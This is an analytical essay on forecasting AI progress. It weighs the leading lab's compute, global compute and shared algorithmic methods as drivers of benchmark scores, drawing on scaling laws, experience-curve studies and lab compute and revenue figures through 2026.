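People who forecast technology costs ran into this difficulty long ago. Since a 1936 study of aeroplanes, researchers have noticed that a product's unit cost often falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. Under a rival rule, which generalises Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year regardless of production.

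Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two rules on 51 products and technologies. The rules tended to forecast about equally well, because cumulative production grows exponentially for many products. If it grows at exactly the same rate every year, the rules are "observationally equivalent", because the yearly fall in cost equals the effect of production multiplied by the growth of production, and no amount of cost data can separate those two factors.

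Lafond and colleagues also worked out how much an uneven driver helps. If Wright's law is correct, the expected squared error of a forecast is

σ² × [τ + (τ²/*m*) × *r*_f² / (*v* + *r*_p²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the yearly noise, τ is the forecast horizon in years, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The driver's average growth is *r*_p in the past and *r*_f in the future, both in logarithms, and *v* is the variance of its past growth. The first term inside the brackets comes from future noise. The second comes from uncertainty about the effect of production, and it shrinks as *v* rises.

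If a forecast uses five years of data to look five years ahead, and average growth is the same before and after, then perfectly steady growth makes the bracket 5 + 5 = 10, the same as for a forecast from the date alone. If past growth varied so much that its standard deviation equalled its average, the bracket would fall to 7.5.

AI compute is much closer to the steady case. OpenAI's three year-end fleet figures give only two growth rates, about 4× and 4.5×, which hardly differ. The world's stock of chips also has the disadvantage of being a running total, like cumulative production, so it smooths out ups and downs in the amounts added to it.

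Two rising series may also fit each other closely only because both have a trend. Lafond and colleagues found warning signs of this problem, called spurious regression, in about half of their cases, so they related yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in production. They acknowledged that this does not solve the problem when production grows very steadily.

Their comparison suggests that a forecaster needs to choose a driver only when its growth might change. If everything continues as before, the date is enough for a forecast. Wright's law helps predict what would happen if production grew faster or slower, but only if production really does lower costs. Likewise, a compute forecast is useful mainly when compute growth is about to change, which is also when choosing the wrong compute series causes the largest errors.

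### Garfinkel's argument about returns

The formula for the ECI also explains the main argument of Garfinkel's 2018 post. Many people took OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner than expected. Garfinkel thought it could just as easily mean they would arrive later, because if compute had been growing faster than people realized, each increase had achieved less than they thought.

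Suppose a forecaster in 2018 believed that the compute behind the best systems doubled every two years, then learned that it doubled every 3.4 months. The discovery doesn't change how much AI had already progressed, but it means that compute doubled about seven times as often as the forecaster thought, so each doubling must have contributed a seventh as much. If compute growth later slows to a doubling every two years, progress will slow to a seventh of its former pace, assuming that compute drives all progress and that the returns to each doubling stay the same.

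The forecaster would also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since the faster rate would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon and people to be disappointed by how little AI could do by then. He considered this more or less the default interpretation, because people usually treat rising research inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending grows exponentially while new drugs arrive at a steady pace. He thought anyone who treated AI differently should explain why.

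The argument depends on having judged past progress correctly. *On AI and Compute*, a reply from 2019, treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If more compute was used than people thought, then either the algorithms were worse than they thought, as Garfinkel assumed, or AI systems were more capable. The reply accepts that Garfinkel's assumption is probably the right default, but leaves some room for the second possibility.

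Garfinkel was right that growth in the largest runs would slow. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that growth after 2018 was about 4.2× a year. If each doubling of compute yields the same amount of progress, the fall from 11× to 4.2× should have slowed progress by about 40%. Nobody can check this properly because the ECI does not go back far enough to cover both periods.

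The data the ECI does cover fit poorly with constant returns to compute. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The known compute series have no comparable jump. If the largest language-model runs grew about 5× a year throughout, the implied gain per tenfold increase in compute rose from 12 points to 22. Additions to the world's stock of chips were growing more slowly by then. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, and a change in how labs train models is a more natural explanation than a change in compute growth. The date of the acceleration is uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

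### Would enough compute be enough?

Garfinkel also considered the strongest argument for optimism, which is that AI may need some minimum amount of compute to do a large share of what people can do. If so, faster growth in compute would let AI reach that threshold sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten, even if the returns so far had been poor.

He thought that for this to work, someone would have to estimate the minimum from evidence other than the returns on compute so far. They would then have to show that developers would reach it before growth stopped, and that having this much compute would be nearly sufficient. He doubted that anyone could make all of these steps convincing. Even if someone did, he thought OpenAI's data should not make anyone much more confident that human-level AI was near. The data would mostly bring the expected date forward for people who already believed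 this.

Carey's figures show why the estimate is difficult. Carey asked how much compute it would take to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, on the theory that a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain could match an eighteen-year-old with that much compute. The answer ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, depending on how much biological detail the simulation included. AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, had already used more compute than the lowest figure.

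The median was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Carey calculated that the largest run would pass this within three and a half years if the trend held. Growth slowed, as Garfinkel expected, but Grok 4 still came close in 2025, seven years after Carey's calculation, with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Frontier capability showed no unusual change when they did. Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI, slightly below a model that OpenAI had released a month earlier. GPT-5, released the following month, scored 150 with about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. This suggests that Carey's argument depended mostly on its third step, from having enough compute to having the capability. It doesn't refute Carey, who assumed an algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

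*On AI and Compute* used a lower estimate, roughly 10^25 FLOP, and predicted a training run of that size within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 exceeded that amount in 2023, about four years after the prediction. The paper also predicted that developers would then have to wait for better algorithms.

A reader's comment on that post identified the source of the disagreement. Some forecasters extrapolate from how quickly AI has been improving. If they didn't know how fast compute was growing, they should expect slower progress after seeing OpenAI's chart. Others compare the compute available with the compute they think human-level AI requires, and they should expect human-level AI sooner after seeing the same chart. The post's author accepted that Garfinkel would be right if people had a good measure of the distance to human-level AI and had already known how quickly that distance was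 shrinking.

For the choice between the leader's compute and everyone else's, a threshold would favour the leader, because the best-resourced lab reaches it first.

### Success attracts compute

Compute drives progress, but progress also leads to more compute, because good models bring in money and labs spend much of it on chips. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "Revenue funds the next leap". Her later piece, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describes a loop in which better technology improves a company's economics, which then pay for more progress. Friar has good reason to advertise such a loop to investors, but she is also well placed to know how OpenAI decides what to spend.

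Better methods can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that advances like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained strong models cheaply, will probably raise spending on compute. Many people had expected DeepSeek's advances to reduce demand for chips.

A lab's compute and ECI scores could rise together even if extra compute did nothing for progress. Suppose better methods alone add 14 points a year to the ECI, each year's improvement quadruples the lab's revenue, and the lab spends a constant share of revenue on chips. A chart of its compute and scores would look the same as if quadrupling compute had produced the 14 points. The difference would appear only if something cut off the supply of chips and the models kept improving anyway. In reality, compute and progress presumably each drive the other, so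 a simple fit is likely to exaggerate compute's effect.

Whether compute or progress came first is weak evidence about which caused the other. Labs order chips because they expect better models and more customers, and a large data centre takes years to build. Compute can therefore arrive before the progress that labs expected when they ordered it.

This problem is worse for the leader's compute, because a lab's success partly determines whether it becomes the leader. Anthropic took the ECI record in June 2026, and its compute spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. More compute may have helped it build the better model, or better models may have brought in the money for compute. The two trends alone are consistent with either explanation.

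### Shared methods and very few leaders

Labs also learn from each other. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released reasoning models too. If one lab's experiments improve every lab's models, each lab's scores will rise along with the leader's compute, the world's compute and its own. That makes it very hard to tell how much of a lab's improvement came from its own compute.

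There are also few labs to compare. Of the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. OpenAI probably had the most compute for at least part of that time, which fits the leader view, but it fits equally well with other explanations, such as OpenAI's early start on reasoning models. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's chip fleet was probably almost as large as OpenAI's, and a small lead in chips can hardly explain ten records against two. Because OpenAI released improved versions every few months, and several of its records beat the previous one by only a point or so, the 13 records provide much less information than 13 independent tests would.

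### Evidence that could separate the views

The clearest test would come from a change in the leader's share of the world's compute. A forecaster could record each view's predictions before the change, then compare them with the next few years of ECI scores. The predictions would differ by only a few points a year, so the new growth rates would have to last long enough for the difference to show.

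The rise in GPU rents in 2026 was a small test of this kind for the typical-compute view. Groups renting on a fixed budget lost almost a quarter of their compute. The best ECI score still rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, about the same pace as before, whereas a literal version of the view would predict that progress stopped. This counts somewhat against the view, but a new idea can take years to get from a small research group into a frontier model, and groups that own their chips lost no compute when rents rose.

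Another approach is to compare models from the same time. The date and the world's total compute are then the same for every model, so neither can explain why one does better. Meta released several sizes of Llama 2 on one day in July 2023, and trained them all on the same amount of data. The version with 70 billion parameters took about ten times as much compute as the one with 7 billion and scores 15 points higher on the ECI. That is less than the 23 points per tenfold that the leader's growth implies, as one would expect if better methods produced part of the yearly gain. (Both scores are uncertain by several points, and the return may be different for larger models.)

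In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) do this on a much larger scale, separating the effects of a model's compute, its developer's particular skill, and progress that all developers share. They also warn that frontier progress may slow considerably if compute growth does. But this kind of comparison can't show whether the shared progress came from the leader's experiments or from thousands of small groups, because every model would benefit either way.

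The best evidence would come from a change in compute that was unrelated to progress in AI. The Second World War caused a similar change in manufacturing: American factories made far more aircraft, ships and weapons because the military needed them, not because they had become cheaper. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used this to separate the effect of production experience on costs from the effect of technological progress that would have happened anyway. The two are hard to distinguish in peacetime, but in the wartime data production was only weakly correlated with time. Both contributed to lower costs, in roughly similar proportions.

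Export controls are the nearest equivalent for AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. If a lab's own compute largely determines how good its models are, Chinese labs should fall further behind as the compute gap grows. If methods spread easily and matter more than a lab's own compute, the gap in model quality should stay fairly small. The controls are a less clean experiment than the war because governments adopted them partly in response to AI progress. Chinese companies could also stockpile chips before new rules took effect, rent computers abroad or work harder on efficient methods. Since the controls did not reduce the leading American labs' compute, they are better evidence of how followers keep up than of what advances the frontier.

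A transfer of chips between leading labs would test the frontier more directly. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from xAI was one such transfer, equal to about a quarter of Anthropic's own fleet. The leader view predicts that such a transfer can speed up frontier progress if the chips go to the lab at the front, while the aggregate view predicts no change. But Anthropic wanted the chips because its models were already selling well, so the transfer was not random.

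## Does more compute at one lab produce better models?

When a developer builds several models in the same way, those with more training compute are reliably better. Differences in compute between the leading labs predict model quality much less reliably. The largest known training run did not produce the best model of its time, and Anthropic took the ECI record in 2026 after spending about 40% as much on compute as OpenAI over the previous two years.

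### Why a hundred small runs don't make one large model

The leader view rests mainly on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its training compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of language models falls steadily as compute rises:

log(error) = *a* − *b* × log(compute)

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the two things that compute pays for, a larger network and more text to train it on:

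loss = *F* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *N* is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. *F* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and the other letters are constants. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*.

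If the network is small, the second term stays large no matter how much text the developer uses. Likewise, the third term stays large if there is too little text. A hundred small runs don't reduce either term, because each run produces its own small network and developers have no general way to merge them into the network that a single run with a hundred times the compute would have produced. They can have the small models vote on an answer, but voting only removes mistakes that the models don't share, and small models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

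The chips used in a large run also have to exchange updates throughout training, so chips scattered among a hundred companies are a poor substitute for the same number in one data centre. Even OpenAI had no single cluster with enough compute to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying "we had to go to multicluster training".

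Scaling laws also imply diminishing returns. Equal multiples of compute bring equal improvements, so a lab that improves its models by going from 1 unit of compute to 10 has to go to 100 to improve them as much again. A lab with many times its rivals' compute should therefore have a large advantage, while a lab with slightly more should have almost none.

### 809 models and one regression

Mertens and colleagues measured how much compute matters among models that people have actually released. They collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard of open models. For each one they looked up the number of parameters and training tokens and multiplied them by six to estimate compute. They then fitted this equation:

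ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of the score *y*, corrected for lucky guesses. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, and 88% has 2. Test scores flatten out as they approach 0% or 100%, and the log-odds scale straightens the curve.

The period effect captures improvements that all developers share. Mertens and colleagues divided the two and a half years into three periods and estimated how much better a model performs than one from an earlier period with the same compute. The developer effect captures what they call a company's "secret sauce", the extra performance it regularly gets from a given amount of compute. They estimated it separately for ten companies and sorted the other developers into three groups by average model size. The model effect captures the remaining differences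 in performance.

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. With a standard error of 0.19, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2. Models from the last period score 0.69 higher than otherwise similar models from the first. Dividing the period effect by the effect of compute turns it into a compute-equivalent gain:

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

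A developer in 2023 would thus have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024 or early 2025.

The regression explains 53% of the variation in scores. The study divides this explained variation among compute, period and developer using a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory. The method adds the three factors to the regression one at a time and measures how much each raises the share explained. The result depends on the order in which they are added, because large models also tend to come from particular companies and later periods, so the method averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

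By this measure, compute explains 32% of the variation among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Model-specific effects account for nearly half of the variation in the full sample. Even within one company in one period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

These shares are far below the study's best-known result, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. That result comes from a separate calculation on just two models.

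### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

The two models are Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had the highest score in the first period (30.2%), and GPT-4.5, which had the highest in the last (84.6%). Mertens and colleagues added up the regression's terms for each model and put compute's share at 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

Such a share depends on where one starts counting, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, but the change from one model to the other doesn't depend on the starting point. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds, which the regression divides as follows (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding).

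| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 5,000 times as much compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods, worth 7.5 times as much compute | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's developer effect compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Model effects | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The first two rows come from multiplying the base-10 logarithm of each factor by the coefficient, 0.79. For 5,000, this gives 3.7 × 0.79 = 2.9, and for 7.5, it gives 0.875 × 0.79 = 0.7. Starting from Llama 2's 30%, the extra compute alone would raise the score to 89%, while the better methods alone would raise it to 46%. If these figures are right, they strongly support the leader view, at least for the size of the largest run.

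But the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high. Five thousand times Llama 2's compute is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the training compute of Grok 4, which came out five months later and had the largest known training run. OpenAI had about 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Running at 30% of their top speed, all of them together would have needed more than a year to perform that many operations. Cost is another reason to doubt the figure. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At the same price per operation, that much compute would have cost about $4 billion, most of what OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024.

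The figure comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes guesses about closed models. Mertens and colleagues used the site's estimates for 16 models because they knew of no other source for them, and they acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain.

There are two lower estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which it labels low-precision. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow says that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4 in the main phase of training, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The next table repeats the calculation with each estimate, keeping the study's other numbers unchanged.

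| GPT-4.5's training compute | Multiple of Llama 2's | Gain from compute | Share of the total gain | Model effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5,000× | 2.9 | 115% | −1.3 |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 260× | 1.9 | 75% | −0.3 |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 80× | 1.5 | 59% | +0.1 |

The last column helps check the compute figures. With the study's own figure, GPT-4.5 looks remarkably inefficient, and a large negative model effect has to cancel much of the gain from compute. Mertens and colleagues accept this result, but overestimating a model's compute will always make the model look inefficient. With Epoch AI's figure, the model effect almost disappears, and compute, shared methods and developer effects together account for the whole gain.

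Compute is still the largest contributor in every row, but its effect may be smaller for large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, an 80-fold increase would add 0.9, slightly more than the 0.8 that shared methods add in that group. The 0.47 estimate is probably too low, because inflated compute figures for the biggest models would also make the returns to compute look smaller than they are.

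### Other trouble with the comparison

Llama 2 70B counts as the first-period leader only because it has the highest score among that period's models in the dataset. It was behind the frontier in 2023. GPT-4 came out four months earlier and used about 26 times as much training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. A comparison that starts from Llama 2 therefore includes Meta's distance behind OpenAI as well as change at the frontier. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the compute of OpenAI's largest model rose three- to tenfold in two years, which corresponds to an increase of 0.4 to 0.8 in log-odds.

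Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 doubtful models and still found that compute was the main source of frontier gains. The best remaining model, DeepSeek V3, scored 73.2%, and they credited compute with 1.5 of its improvement over Llama 2. But this comparison also has a problem, because they put DeepSeek V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for its 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 37 billion of those parameters for each token. Counting just those gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times Llama 2's compute.

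A fourfold increase is worth 0.5, while the actual rise from 30.2% to 73.2% is 1.8. So compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement in the one comparison where the compute of both models is well documented. (The study's table lists the actual rise as 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison.) DeepSeek V3 is unusually efficient and was not the best model in the world, so this comparison doesn't estimate compute's share at the frontier. But because of this result, the check without the doubtful models supports the 80–90% figure much less than it seems to.

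The sample is also less varied than its 809 models suggest. On the leaderboard, 770 of the entries are versions of only 211 base models, which other people often adjusted with a little further training. The study assigns each version the compute of its base model. It therefore has plenty of evidence about how much adjustments matter, but much less about the effect of training a bigger model from scratch. The estimates for the leading labs are particularly rough. OpenAI's estimated developer effect makes its models 10 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, but one standard error either way gives a range from 1.4 to 79 times.

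Better data on training compute would not solve another problem, which is that labs do not allocate compute at random. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained on a podcast that a lab runs experiments before a large run because "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing", according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. If labs save their largest runs for their best methods, the regression will overstate the effect of compute, because some of the improvement came from those methods. The experiments also use compute, none of which is in the dataset. A lab that gets more out of each run because it has tested a thousand variations will therefore appear to have a secret sauce, even though part of its advantage comes from having more compute for experiments.

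Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because nobody has good data on the compute these models use while answering. They report that including the ten excluded models would make frontier progress look less dependent on scale, although scale would still matter most. All of the leading models since early 2025 have been reasoning models, so the study is better evidence about how labs made progress before then than about how they have made it since.

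### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

GPT-4.5 scored about as well on benchmarks as scaling laws predicted, or slightly better. tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with compute from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and used that trend to project from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Meta released all eight models within eight months in 2024, so their methods can't have differed much.

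Many people were still disappointed by GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. The model was also expensive to run. Lockwood lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times the price of the earlier GPT-4o.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better and very likely took less compute to train. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI explains the change by distinguishing two phases of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, the developer improves the model's behaviour and skills, for instance by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct solutions. Until 2024 developers typically used about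 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training had used so little compute to begin with. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

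OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that it lacked the time, experiment compute and post-training data to do this well, and that competition discouraged it from waiting. Pre-training at a much larger scale would also have tied up chips that OpenAI needed to serve users and run experiments. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months.

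GPT-5 was probably still the more expensive model to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the compute used in its largest training run fell between the two models. The research and development spending fits the improvement better than the size of the largest training run does.

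In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models took less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would come to more than 50-fold over the same period. So for most of that time, the best models were not the ones trained with the most compute.

Epoch AI did not expect this to last. Labs were scaling up post-training so quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, leaving no more gains to be had from small amounts of compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders know too little about how recent closed models were trained to check this prediction.

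### Grok 4's very large run

xAI took the opposite course to OpenAI. It had already used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP on Grok 3, and Grok 4 went slightly higher. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Others suspected that Grok 4 lacked improvements that rival labs had found through experiments.

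The Llama 2 models allow a rough estimate of how much the difference in methods mattered. Among them, a tenfold increase in compute came with 15 more points on the ECI. At that rate, Grok 4's eightfold advantage in compute over GPT-5 should have put it about 13 points ahead, but it scored 3 points lower. OpenAI's methods therefore added about 16 or 17 points, as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would have. The rate comes from older and much smaller models, so the twelvefold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but it is hard to dispute that OpenAI's methods were better.

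"The leader's compute" can mean a lab's total fleet or its largest training run, and Grok 4 also shows how much the two can differ. At the end of 2025, xAI probably had the smallest fleet of the five best-resourced labs, little more than a third the size of OpenAI's. It could still carry out the largest known training run because it used a larger share of its chips on one model. OpenAI kept a larger share for experiments and for serving users, and it had the better model.

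### Five labs compared

If compute decides which lab has the best models, the labs with the most chips at the end of 2025 should have been ahead in 2026. The compute figures here are Epoch AI's medians, in H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Fleet at the end of 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Held the ECI record in September; level with Anthropic in November |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Behind the top two in coding by AI agents in May, but still in the race |
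| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Took the ECI record in June and again in November |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Spending heavily in May to catch up |
| xAI | 0.62 million | Agreed by May to rent half of its end-2025 fleet to Anthropic |

The top-scoring lab changed repeatedly. Anthropic took the record in June with Claude Fable 5. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, although it led in mathematics and not in software engineering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, when GPT-6 Astra's score was 169. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI found roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

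Leading models are often too close in capability to rank with confidence. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The evidence for the three labs below them is older and less precise. Epoch AI described their positions in May 2026 and wrote that the labs with the most compute were "not necessarily the leaders in model quality".

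A strict version of the leader view, that the lab with the most compute has the best model, fits the evidence poorly. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds as many chips as OpenAI, and fewer than Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, a little over half as many as OpenAI.

Comparing total compute somewhat exaggerates OpenAI's advantage, because Anthropic gave a larger share of its compute to research. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. OpenAI split its compute about equally between the two, with $8 billion or $9 billion going to research. Anthropic's research budget was therefore about half of OpenAI's, which is still a large disadvantage, but it took the record within six months.

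### How Anthropic's revenue bought compute

Chips installed at the end of 2025 are also an imperfect measure of the compute used for the models of late 2026, because Anthropic's compute grew very quickly in between. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that the company's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grew about 3× a year.

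In 2025 Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, 42% of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent. If OpenAI spread its planned $50 billion for 2026 evenly over the year, Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about 80% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's spending then grew 4× a year and OpenAI's grew 3×, Anthropic would catch up in about nine months.

The gap in chips is probably closing more slowly than the gap in dollars. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure went to short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than the same chips under a multi-year contract, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a news item from the Chinese business site TMTPost. That spending was 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before.

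The order of events gives some evidence about what caused what. By September 2025, Anthropic's models had been consistently outperforming OpenAI's at coding, although Anthropic's compute budget was then less than half of OpenAI's. Customers paid for that performance, and *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI's also grew quickly, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

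Anthropic's spending on compute then rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second and almost $10 billion in the third. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers. So Anthropic put most of its new compute into building better models, which may well have contributed to some of its later records.

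Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, so a compute advantage can't explain its success at coding. Investor funding complicates this slightly because it let Anthropic spend more than it earned, but investors were also responding to how well its models sold.

Anthropic is committing to far more compute than its present revenue could pay for. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports commitments of more than $895 billion, mostly for infrastructure, with about half due before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. A lab can thus buy compute based on revenue it only expects, and if its next models disappoint, it may end up with far more chips than sales of those models would have paid for.

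### Who is first and who is in the leading group

Because compute has diminishing returns, forecasters might still be able to use it to identify which labs are near the front, even if they can't use it to identify which of those labs is ahead. The next table converts some of the gaps between labs into ECI points, using the Llama 2 models' rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It assumes that a lab with twice the chips uses twice the compute for its best model. The last column compares the result with the frontier's usual progress of 14 points a year.

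| Difference in compute | Expected lead on the ECI | Equivalent progress at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× (OpenAI over Google DeepMind) | 0.6 points | 2 weeks |
| 1.5× (OpenAI over Anthropic) | 2.5 points | 2 months |
| 2.8× (OpenAI over xAI) | 7 points | 6 months |
| 10× | 15 points | 13 months |

Leading labs release new models every few months, so a two-month lead from extra chips can disappear when a rival releases its model later or finds one good method. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took turns at or near the top within about two months, during which neither lab's stock of chips can have changed much. To make up for a tenfold difference in compute, however, a lab would need more than a year's worth of better methods. No lab with around a tenth of the leaders' compute has set an ECI record since reasoning models arrived.

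The records fit this well. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the only labs to have set one since September 2024, and they also have the three largest fleets by Epoch AI's median estimates. But with only five labs, this match would occur by chance one time in ten. The fleet ranking is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 0.6 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for Meta and 0.8 to 1.7 million for Anthropic, so Meta may have had more compute than Anthropic without coming close to a record.

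OpenAI and Anthropic bought many of their chips with revenue from good models, which must also explain part of the match between compute and model quality. Google and Meta are more informative here, because they paid for theirs mainly with advertising money, which didn't depend on how good their models were. Only one of them is in the leading group. xAI, which had its own wealthy backers, ended up renting its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to a competitor for as much as $15 billion a year. xAI may have got a good deal at that price, but a lab held back mainly by a shortage of chips would have had a strong reason to refuse.

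Meta's late start could reasonably explain why it had no model near the front in May 2026. It used about half of its chips for recommendations and advertising until mid-2025, and moved decisively towards frontier models only late that year, when Mark Zuckerberg promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". A lab needs time to hire people, run experiments and train a model, so the May 2026 results were an early test. If Meta still has no model near the front after another year or two with a fleet of that size, it will be hard to maintain that compute is enough to get a lab into the leading group.

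## How much compute does it take to find better methods, and who gains from them?

Researchers found many of the methods behind today's language models with very little compute. About half of those used in two leading open models needed no more than one server with eight H100s to develop. This is the best evidence for the typical-compute view. But newer methods have taken far more compute to develop, and some of the most valuable ones help large training runs much more than small ones.

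### What 36 methods cost to find

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Both models were among the best open ones when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail. Barnett excluded methods that neither these models nor their direct predecessors used, even if other researchers had cited them often.

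For each method, Barnett estimated the total compute used for all the models in the paper that introduced it. The total for the Transformer was about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the variants that its inventors trained to see which parts of the design mattered. They trained all the models on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At 30% of top speed, that machine would need about 18 days, and four H100s would need nine hours.

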